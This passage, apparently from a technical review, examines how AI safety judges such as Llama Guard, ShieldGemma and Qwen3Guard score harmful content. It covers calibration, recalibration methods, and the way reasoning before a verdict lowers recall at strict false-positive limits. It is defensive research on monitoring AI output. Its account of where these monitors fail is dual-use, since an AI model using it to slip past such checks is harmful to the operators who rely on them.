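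Qwen gave a graded score, so its threshold could be tuned. This helped somewhat, but Qwen remained a poor judge. Taking the likelier word as the verdict would have accepted 96–99% of unsupported records. Tuned log-odds thresholds reduced this to 77–85%, while rejecting about one valid record in ten.

If neither verdict word appeared in the window, Liu and Zhao excluded the record and counted it as a scoring error rather than giving it a score in the middle of the scale, which would have looked like real uncertainty. If only one word appeared, they kept the score but counted the case separately. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) handled missing words differently for judges that monitor AI agents. When no verdict word came back, they used the verdict the judge had written, scored as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. This keeps every input in the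 test, but a substituted 1 outranks every real score. If more than 1% of harmless inputs received a substituted 1, the operator could keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% only by flagging nothing.

Some providers do not return probabilities, which limits what an operator can measure. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard in 2023, Microsoft's Azure service returned only a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category of harm, and GPT-4 returned only its answer. Neither could be included in the main comparison, which used the area under the precision-recall curve. By July 2024, Google's ShieldGemma team could score GPT-4 from the log-probability of its first token.

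### The prompt is part of the score

A threshold is valid only for the exact prompt it was set on. Weng and colleagues wrote 15 versions of the same instruction for seven models that read both images and text. All the versions had the same meaning and used the same verdict letters, but the score for a given input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across them, depending on the model and benchmark. The probabilities before renormalisation varied by similar amounts, so the renormalisation formula did not cause the variation.

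The wording also changed the ranking. For Gemma-3-12B on the UnsafeBench test, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.35 with the worst wording, which is worse than guessing, to 0.81 with the best. The median was 0.79, so most wordings worked reasonably well and a few failed badly. Averaging the 15 scores avoids depending on a single bad wording but takes 15 queries per input.

Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed format, was steadier than those general-purpose models. Adding OpenAI's categories, descriptions and a few examples to its prompt raised the area under its precision-recall curve on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 0.837 to 0.872. But a longer policy can still change the scores a lot. When Liu and Zhao asked Gemma to check four more statements, all true, its median log-odds fell by 46 and the share of valid records it accepted fell from 93% to 3%. An operator who adds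 a category to a judge's policy will probably need to reset the threshold.

Scores can also change between runs of the same prompt. Liu and Zhao ran every job twice. Qwen's log-odds typically changed by 0.2 to 0.5 between runs, while those of the other two models hardly changed. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With such a judge, an input close to the threshold can pass on one run and be flagged on the next.

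### How named judges define their scores

Inan and colleagues define a first-token score for Llama Guard but don't specify whether to renormalise, and later users have handled this differently. Pramod and colleagues renormalise over "safe" and "unsafe" for Llama Guard 4. Chu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 into TWGuard, take the probability p of the token the model writes and set the score to p if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe".

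*ShieldGemma* (2024), the report on Google's family of judges, describes a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text breaks a given rule. Its score has two adjustable constants, T and α:

score = (e^(L_yes/T) + α) / (e^(L_yes/T) + e^(L_no/T) + 2α)

L_yes and L_no are the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Google's reported results use T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the ordinary renormalised score. A larger T pulls scores towards 0.5 but keeps their order. A positive α also pulls scores towards 0.5, most strongly when neither word is likely, which can change their order.

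These definitions agree when the two words have nearly all the probability. The next table shows two invented inputs for which they differ. On input X, the judge assigns 0.40 to "unsafe" and 0.35 to "safe". On input Y, it assigns 0.05 to "unsafe" and 0.40 to "safe", with the rest spread over many other tokens.

| Definition | Input X | Input Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
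| Renormalised over the two words | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| TWGuard's rule | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| ShieldGemma's formula with α = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

TWGuard's rule ranks Y above X, although the judge would call Y safe and X unsafe, because the rule counts all the stray probability on Y as evidence of harm. A judge fine-tuned to write only two words will rarely assign this much stray probability, so the flaw probably had little effect on Chu and colleagues' results. It could have a large effect with an untuned model.

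The definitions also differ in how they treat categories of harm. ShieldGemma checks one type of harm per prompt, and Google's team used the highest score as the score for the whole text. If each of six checks had a false-positive rate of 1% at some threshold, the combined judge could flag up to 6% of harmless inputs. The operator therefore has to set the threshold on the highest score, not on each check. Llama Guard normally checks all its categories at once. To get a score for a single category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and read the first token as before.

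*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents a judge that uses the renormalised score with an adjustable threshold, and suggests settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which are −0.85, 0 and 0.85 in log-odds. That range is too narrow to be useful for a judge with very confident verdicts. In Liu and Zhao's Qwen results, only 2 of the 400 records had log-odds between −1 and 1, so switching between the three settings would have changed at most two verdicts.

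### Three-level labels

Qwen3Guard, a family of judges from Alibaba's Qwen team, offers an extra label where other judges offer a threshold. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the verdicts safe, unsafe, and controversial. The controversial label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. The operator treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

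To create the middle label, "controversial", the team split its training data in half and trained two judges on each half, one inclined to answer "unsafe" and the other "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and the examples on which the two disagreed were labelled controversial. The label thus marks inputs whose classification depends on where the boundary between safe and unsafe is set, so the three labels together form a rough score.

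A third label helps when policies differ. On ToxicChat, whose labels are permissive, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode when trained with three labels, compared with 71.1 when trained with two. On the stricter Aegis benchmark, the order was reversed, with 90.9 in strict mode, 86.1 for the two-label version and 75.3 in loose mode. The report's averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, so an operator can match them only by knowing in advance which mode suits the traffic.

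Strict and loose modes give only two operating points, and neither may meet a low limit on false positives. In Chu and colleagues' test on Taiwanese prompts, strict mode flagged 3.9% of harmless inputs, about three times the rate of loose mode, which implies roughly 1.3% for loose mode. Both rates exceed a 1% limit. An operator could instead send inputs labelled controversial to human reviewers, but Wang and Li object that this makes moderation more expensive.

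Qwen3Guard's answer begins with the fixed text "Safety:", so its first token carries no information about the verdict. Wang and Li also argue that the model therefore cannot have an adjustable threshold, but the operator can supply "Safety:" as part of the input and read the logits of the three verdict words that may follow. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) scores Qwen3Guard by the probability of "Unsafe", or in a strict variant by the sum of the probabilities of "Unsafe" and "Controversial", and sets thresholds at a false-positive rate of 1%. Pramod and colleagues count "Controversial" at half weight and divide by the total for all three words.

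The weight given to "Controversial" affects how inputs are ranked. Suppose Qwen3Guard assigns one input a probability of 0.5 each for "Safe" and "Unsafe", and assigns another a probability of 1 for "Controversial". The probability of "Unsafe" alone ranks the first input higher, at 0.5 against 0. The strict sum ranks the second higher, at 1 against 0.5. With half weight, both score 0.5, so no threshold can separate them.

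## Are these scores calibrated, and does recalibration help at a strict threshold?

A score computed from token probabilities lies between 0 and 1, but it is not necessarily the probability that a text is harmful. Most judges are overconfident. Standard corrections can reduce this overconfidence, but the most common ones do not help an operator with a fixed limit on false positives, because they do not change how inputs are ranked.

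### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a judge's confidence in its verdicts with how often they are right. With two labels, the confidence is the larger of the score and 1 minus the score, so a score of 0.1 is a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence. The tester sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence and adds up the gaps:

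ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. An invented judge with 1,000 verdicts shows the arithmetic:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
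| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.088 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.098, an ECE of 9.8%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the judge is overconfident.

The measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose half the verdicts in a bin have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 91% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.95, so the bin shows no gap. Splitting it in two reveals a gap of 7 points in each half. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, warn that fixed bins work badly when scores crowd together at one end of the scale, as safety judges' scores do.

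Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed from averages within bins, and a strict threshold usually lies inside a single bin. With 15 equal-width bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1. If an operator's threshold is 0.9999, inputs just above and just below it are averaged together, so ECE doesn't measure whether the judge ranks them correctly. ECE is even less informative when harm is rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that always answered "safe" with complete confidence would have an ECE of only 0.01%.

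Averaging also hides differences between harmful and harmless inputs, and only the harmless ones affect the false-positive rate. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four purpose-built judges on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless items.

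### How well calibrated are current judges?

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement of judges' calibration in 2024, testing nine judges on twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the answers. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar, though each set had fewer than 70 answers.

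On jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile. An F1 that high means roughly 87% or more of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the calibration error. The rest would have to come from correct verdicts with low confidence, which Liu and colleagues do not discuss.

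Hu's results for the four purpose-built judges show how little ECE tells an operator about false positives:

| Judge | ECE | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 7.6% | 18.7% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard | 9.2% | 13.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15.5% | 4.8% | 65.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 49.8% |

The better calibrated a judge was, the more often it flagged harmless items at its default threshold. An operator who chose the judge with the lowest ECE would therefore have picked the one with the most false alarms. However, four judges are too few to establish a rule, and the training data of Aegis and WildGuard overlapped with some of the test sets.

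Newer judges still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve existing judges with its own, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average error at 8.75%. Llama Guard 3 followed at 9.5%, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%. Yet Qwen3Guard ranked inputs best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1%, against 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard. Some of Qwen3Guard's overconfidence probably comes from a policy mismatch. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, so many of its confident verdicts would count as mistakes under permissive labels.

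### How LLaDA-Guard scores a text

Most generative judges read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard starts from a label and measures how well the text fits it, a method called class-conditional scoring. The underlying model is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text from the visible tokens on both sides. Judging a prompt takes four steps:

1. Write the label "unsafe" into the input and hide a random 15% of the prompt's tokens.
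2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens that were really there, and scale the sum up to the length of the whole prompt.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, three in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the label "safe", and subtract that average from the one for "unsafe".

The difference estimates log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe). If the averages are −210 for "unsafe" and −213 for "safe", the difference is 3, and the text is about 20 times as likely under the label "unsafe" as under "safe". When harmful and harmless texts are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of harm of sigmoid(3), or 95%. When only one text in 10,000 is harmful, the operator has to add ln(1/9,999), or −9.2, to the difference, and the probability drops to 0.2%.

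When LLaDA-Guard, a diffusion model, scores a response, it hides only the response's tokens and leaves the prompt visible. This is meant to stop the prompt from deciding the verdict. Liu and colleagues had found that Llama Guard 3's probability of "safe" for a blank response was 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with safe and then unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for prompts and responses, showed almost no increase, so an operator can avoid the problem without a diffusion model.

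Class-conditional scoring is appealing in theory for strict thresholds because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the two likelihoods were exact, a threshold on their ratio would give the highest possible recall at any false-positive rate. LLaDA-Guard only estimates the likelihoods from a few random selections, so the guarantee does not apply, and Lek and colleagues do not report its recall at a fixed false-positive rate. At its default threshold, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a set of requests that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

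Class-conditional scoring had a higher area under the precision-recall curve on five datasets than reading a verdict directly from the same model, 91.6% against 88.9%. The comparison gives class-conditional scoring an advantage, because the model was fine-tuned to reconstruct texts and not to predict labels. Class-conditional scoring also takes six passes through the model, while an ordinary judge takes one.

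### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

An operator can also recalibrate an existing judge without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T before the sigmoid turns them into a probability. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 50%. With T = 3, log-odds of 6 become 2, and a score of 99.8% becomes 88%. The operator chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a labelled sample.

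Contextual calibration needs no labelled sample. The operator gives the judge a text without content, such as a single space, and treats its answer as a bias to remove. Each label's probability is divided by that label's probability for the space, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For two labels, this adds the same constant to the log-odds of every input:

c = ln(P(safe | space) / P(unsafe | space))

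Liu and colleagues tried both methods. The table gives average ECE for some of their judges:

| Judge | Task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard | prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | responses | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
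| MD-Judge | responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

The gains from temperature scaling were small partly because Liu and colleagues chose T on one dataset, XSTest, and used it on all the others. Fitting T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix instead reduced Llama Guard's calibration error on that dataset's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. Hu fitted T on half of the pooled items, and on the other half it cut the calibration errors of the six general-purpose models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign of severe overconfidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced a fast classifier's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

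Contextual calibration can go wrong, as it does with WildGuard. WildGuard reasonably gives an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, but the method treats this as bias and adds 5.3 to the log-odds that each prompt is unsafe. Any prompt with an original unsafe score above 0.5% is then classified as unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless, the calibration error rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, it fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, but any judge that called everything unsafe with near certainty would have a similarly low error there.

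### Why recall at a fixed false-positive rate stays the same

If two inputs have log-odds z₁ > z₂, then dividing both by a positive T gives z₁/T > z₂/T, and adding c to both gives z₁ + c > z₂ + c. The sigmoid is increasing, so the new scores have the same order as the old ones. Inputs that had equal scores remain tied.

For any threshold t on the original log-odds, a threshold of t/T after temperature scaling flags exactly the same inputs, as does a threshold of t + c after contextual calibration. Each recalibrated threshold likewise matches an original one, so recalibration neither adds nor removes operating points. Recall at 1% false positives and the area under the curve therefore can't change on a given dataset.

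Recalibration changes the threshold that the operator has to set. An operator who left WildGuard's threshold at 0.5 after contextual calibration would see many more flags and might mistake the increase for an improvement in the judge.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) confirms this with vision models. It used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. When the threshold was set to accept 80% of a reference sample, the raw and recalibrated scores gave identical decisions for all 88 pairs of model and data source. When the threshold was fixed at 0.9, recalibration changed the decisions, and the error rate among accepted inputs fell from 7.9% to 5.4% on one source.

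The proof requires the same T or c for every input. Fitting a separate temperature for each category of harm and then pooling the scores can change the order of inputs from different categories. Rounding can also create ties. Log-odds of 13 and 15 give different probabilities in single precision, but after WildGuard's shift of 5.3 both round to 1.

With three labels, temperature scaling can change the order of scores even in exact arithmetic. Suppose Qwen3Guard gives one input a probability of 0.50 for "Safe", 0.50 for "Unsafe" and almost zero for "Controversial". For another input, the logit of "Unsafe" is 1 and the other two are 0, which gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.58. With T = 2, the probability of "Unsafe" stays at 0.50 for the first input and falls to 0.45 for the second.

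### Isotonic regression and ties

Isotonic regression sorts labelled examples by score and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels, without assuming a formula for the correction. Whenever a group has a larger share of harmful examples than the next higher-scoring group, the algorithm merges the two and gives every example in them the combined share as its new score. For the fifteen requests in the opening table, this leaves only four different scores: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

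Liu and colleagues did not test the method, but its effect on a strict threshold follows from the merging. Suppose a judge scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs:

| Original score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 1 | 95.2% | 0.976 |
| 0.98 | 60 | 1 | 98.4% | 0.976 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 98 | 16.9% | 0.169 |

The second group contains a larger share of harmful inputs than the first, so isotonic regression merges them and gives every input in the merged group the same score. Before merging, a threshold of 0.99 gave 20% recall at 1% false positives. After merging, any threshold that flags this top group also flags its two harmless inputs. That exceeds the 1% limit, so recall at 1% false positives falls to zero. The area under the curve still rises slightly, from 0.888 to 0.890.

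Berta and colleagues explain this rise by proving that, on the data used for fitting, isotonic regression turns the judge's curve into its convex hull, the tightest outline around the curve that never bends inwards. The area under the curve therefore cannot shrink. But an operator can reach the points along the hull's straight stretches only by flagging a random part of a group of inputs with tied scores. In the example, flagging each input in the top group with a probability of one half would give 40% recall and 1% false positives on average. Few operators would want to explain to users that chance decided whether they got an answer. It is simpler to keep the original score for the threshold and use the recalibrated one only where a probability is needed.

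Collecting more examples reduces the ties only slowly. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that n labelled examples can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different scores. The limit is about 90 for 1,000 examples and 410 for 10,000, and most samples will produce fewer. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, had 60 calibration examples, for which their exact formula gives a maximum of 14 different scores. *NEXUS* used Platt scaling instead, partly because isotonic regression might have overfitted so small a sample.

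Because isotonic regression creates ties, with many examples sharing each score, Rossellini and colleagues could prove that its calibration error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the data. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, which gives different scores different calibrated values.

### What calibration is still good for

An operator who applies the cost rule directly to scores needs them to be calibrated. Suppose the rule sets the threshold at a 10% probability of harm, and the judge is so overconfident that it needs scaling with T = 5. A raw score of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.2. Dividing by 5 gives −0.44, or a probability of 39%. A raw threshold of 0.1 would therefore let through every input with a probability of harm between 10% and 39%. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that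 isotonic regression never raises the total cost on the data used to fit it when the threshold follows the cost rule. If half the examples used for fitting were harmful, the operator must also correct for the lower prevalence in real traffic, as in the LLaDA-Guard example.

Temperature scaling can change recall at a fixed false-positive rate when several judges are combined. Suppose an operator adds the log-odds from two judges. The first gives an input +12 but needs a temperature of T = 6 to correct its overconfidence, while the second is well calibrated and gives the input −3. The raw sum is +9, so the first judge's score largely determines the result. Dividing that score by 6 changes the sum to 2 − 3 = −1. The sums for other inputs move by different amounts, so the combined ranking changes. The operator has to measure whether it improves on labelled data.

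The same applies to a judge with a separate score for each category of harm. If the scores for violence are more overconfident than those for fraud, a single threshold treats the two categories unequally, and calibrating each category can correct this. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, prefers to put all detectors on a common scale of false-positive rates, where a score of 0.5 always means that 0.1% of harmless inputs score at least as high, and 0.7 means 0.01%. Fitting the scale requires only harmless examples, and a threshold keeps its meaning when a new version of the detector replaces the old one. Berlin stresses that the scale makes thresholds consistent but does not make the detector better at catching harm.

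Operators also use confidence to decide which inputs to send to human reviewers. When Hu removed the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo's ECE was almost the same as Qwen's (12.7% against 12.6%), but its confidence was a much poorer guide to which verdicts were wrong. Temperature scaling would not have helped, because it keeps verdicts in the same order of confidence, so Hu would have removed the same half. It does help an operator who reviews every input with a probability of harm between, say, 20% and 80%, because an overconfident judge puts few inputs in that range and many of its mistakes never reach a reviewer.

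## What does reasoning before the verdict do to the score?

Writing out a chain of reasoning before the verdict changes how a safety judge ranks inputs, so it can change recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Recalibration can't, because it keeps inputs in the same order. In the experiments published so far, reasoning first usually makes the judge slightly more accurate at its default threshold but much worse when false positives are limited to 1%.

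### The same models with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues ran the most direct test, which they released in October 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They had nine language models judge the same texts twice, once with reasoning and once without. In the runs without reasoning, the input ended with the opening of a short record, so the next word had to be "Safe" or "Unsafe". The researchers read the logits of those two words and renormalised them. In the runs with reasoning, the model wrote its reasoning first, then the researchers added the same opening and read the same two logits. For the three models that reason by default, they switched reasoning off by inserting an empty thinking block.

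The safety texts came from nine benchmarks, four of prompts and five of responses. One of the nine models was a Llama-3-8B that Chegini and colleagues had fine-tuned on the training data of GuardReasoner, about 127,000 examples that each include a chain of reasoning. The table gives averages weighted by the size of each benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Without |
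|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.6% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distillation) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
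| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the nine models, though by less than one percentage point for three of them. It lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate for all nine. For the fine-tuned model and the three that reason by default, recall was higher without reasoning in 34 of 36 benchmark comparisons. The general-purpose models were less consistent. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, did better with reasoning on three of the nine benchmarks.

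With reasoning, the fine-tuned model's default verdicts caught 76.9% of harmful texts and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. An operator who then raised the threshold to limit false positives to 1% would catch only 13.8% of harmful texts. At looser limits, recall was still lower with reasoning than without, but the gap was smaller. At 5% false positives, recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

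The size of the loss also depends on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Chegini and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a stated confidence as well as a verdict. With that prompt, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives, computed from the verdict words, was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Asking for a confidence doubled recall with reasoning but hardly changed recall without it. The choice of verdict words mattered less. With Qwen2.5-32B on ToxicChat, reasoning was 13 points behind whether the labels were in capitals or lower case.

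### How a harmless request reached 99% "unsafe"

To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning chain off after each token, added the opening of the verdict, and read the score. One example was a harmless request to Llama-3-8B for the script of a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools.

The score began at 9% and fell to 0% while the reasoning described a creative project about using AI tools. Within two tokens of the word "However", it was 65%. It rose and fell over the next few dozen tokens, as the reasoning noted that context was missing and mentioned online safety. Once the reasoning mentioned people who might be "vulnerable to scams or get-rich-quick schemes", the score stayed above 90%, and it finished at 99%. The request had not changed, but the model had written down a concern about it, and each later token built on that concern.

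The average score of the harmless texts that a model ended up flagging rose during the reasoning in the same way for every model plotted. Part of this rise comes from how the texts were selected. A text counts as a false positive only if its final score is above 50%, so the average for false positives must end above 50% wherever it began. The average also leaves out harmless texts that began with high scores but that the reasoning cleared.

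Chegini and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's verdicts with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model flagged 1,095 harmless texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false positives, which left 453. Overall accuracy still fell, presumably because the model missed more harmful texts. These counts suggest that reasoning doesn't push harmless texts towards "unsafe" in general, but the ones it fails to clear are a problem because their scores end up as high as those of real violations.

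### What the score measures after a chain

Without reasoning, the score is the probability of "unsafe" given the text. When the model reasons first, the score is the probability of "unsafe" given both the text and the chain of reasoning. By then the chain already contains an argument for one side, and a language model predicts whatever best continues the words so far. If the chain ends by warning of "unsafe or misleading content", the word "safe" would be an odd continuation, even if the text was a borderline case.

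The two probabilities are related. If a judge's direct verdict agreed with its reasoning on average, then:

P(unsafe | text) = Σ P(chain | text) × P(unsafe | text, chain)

The sum runs over every chain of reasoning the judge might write. Suppose that for some text, 70% of possible chains end in a score of 0.999 and 30% in a score of 0.001. The average is about 0.70, which reasonably reflects the judge's uncertainty. But the judge writes only one chain, so the operator sees either 0.999 or 0.001.

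Training can make this worse. GuardReasoner's training data pairs each reasoning chain with the verdict it supports. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that developers often produce such chains by giving a larger model the correct label and asking it to justify that label. In such data, the correct verdict can always be predicted from the chain. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct verdict word, so a model that gives the supported verdict a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 per example, and one that gives it 99.9% has a loss of 0.001. Training therefore pushes the model toward near certainty, even on borderline texts. A model trained on verdicts alone sees similar borderline texts with different labels, so it minimizes its loss by giving them intermediate scores.

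The results for Llama-3-8B fit this account. Fine-tuning on GuardReasoner's data lowered the model's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 29.5% to 13.8% with reasoning, and raised it from 31.8% to 40.0% without reasoning.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the same narrowing outside safety in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They asked models to rate the quality of answers from 1 to 9 and looked at the probabilities of all nine ratings. On one benchmark, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. The lost spread was useful because, when GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both answers in a pair, the probability-weighted average of all nine ratings still picked the better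 answer 72% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the reasoning and using the average instead of the most likely rating raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.3%.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* found that weak judges accepted more answers as correct when they were shown another model's reasoning along with its answer. This suggests that a written argument can sway a model.

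That 2026 study attributes the effect to reasoning chains that stay coherent after an early mistake, so a wrong answer comes with a plausible explanation. A reasoning judge is in a similar position when it rereads its own chain.

Making the model argue both sides recovers only a little of the recall lost to reasoning, so one-sided argument isn't the whole problem. Chegini and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on the AegisSafety prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 44.0% with no reasoning, 15.9% with ordinary reasoning, and about 21% when the model had to list reasons for both verdicts first. Even after listing those reasons, the model still had to settle on one side before the verdict.

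### Why extreme scores alone do no harm

It is tempting to stop there and blame the extreme scores. But squeezing scores towards 0 and 1 keeps their order, just as temperature scaling does, so something else has to go wrong. Five invented inputs, scored in log-odds, show what:

| Input | Truth | Without reasoning | Same scores × 5 | After a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.0 | 15.0 | 12 |
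| B | harmful | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| C | harmless | 1.0 | 5.0 | 13 |
| D | harmless | 0.5 | 2.5 | −9 |
| E | harmless | −2.0 | −10.0 | −12 |

Multiplying the scores by five makes the judge far too confident, but a threshold just above C still catches both harmful inputs with no false positives. The chain of reasoning produces equally extreme scores but gives C the highest one. At the default threshold of 0, the chain raises accuracy from 60% to 80% because the judge no longer flags D. With no false positives allowed, however, it reduces recall from 100% to zero.

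Chegini and colleagues found this pattern in real scores when they plotted QwQ-32B's log-odds. Reasoning stretched the scores of harmless texts further into the high range, where more of them passed the 1% threshold. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75.1% to 77.1% but cut its recall at 1% false positives from 27.0% to 1.9%.

Their tables also allow a rough check of how much the score still says once a judge has flagged a text. On ToxicChat, the fine-tuned model with reasoning flags 6.7% of harmless prompts by default. Meeting a 1% limit means keeping about 15% of those false alarms. If the order of the flagged prompts were random, the operator would also keep about 15% of the correct flags, and recall would drop from 88.4% to 13.2%. The next table compares this random figure with the measured one:

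| Benchmark | Default false-positive rate | Default recall | Recall at 1% if order were random | Measured, with reasoning | Measured, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7% | 88.4% | 13.2% | 27.3% | 63.0% |
| WildGuard prompts | 7.9% | 88.3% | 11.2% | 23.7% | 60.2% |
| BeaverTails | 14.3% | 71.0% | 5.0% | 8.4% | 30.7% |
| HarmBench | 44.1% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| XSTest | 17.9% | 97.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 78.2% |

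On the first three benchmarks, the score after a chain of thought does about twice as well as random order, so it still holds some information, but on the last two it does worse than random.

The oddest result is on XSTest, which tests whether a model overreacts to requests that merely look dangerous. The published percentages fit a set of 78 harmful and 368 harmless responses, so a 1% limit allows three false positives. At that limit, the judge catches 61 of the harmful responses without reasoning, but the same judge catches none with reasoning. At a 5% limit, which allows 18 false positives, it catches two with reasoning. At least 19 harmless responses therefore scored at least as high as the third-highest harmful one. Saturated scores can't fully explain this, because if all the flagged responses had tied, recall would have been zero at the 5% limit too.

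### LeanGuard and the same-base comparison

Chegini and colleagues had switched reasoning off in models that could reason. In June 2026, Na tested whether it is worth training a judge to reason in the first place. Na trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on the GuardReasoner data in the same way, except that one learned to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other learned to write only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. With T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na puts less weight on that result.

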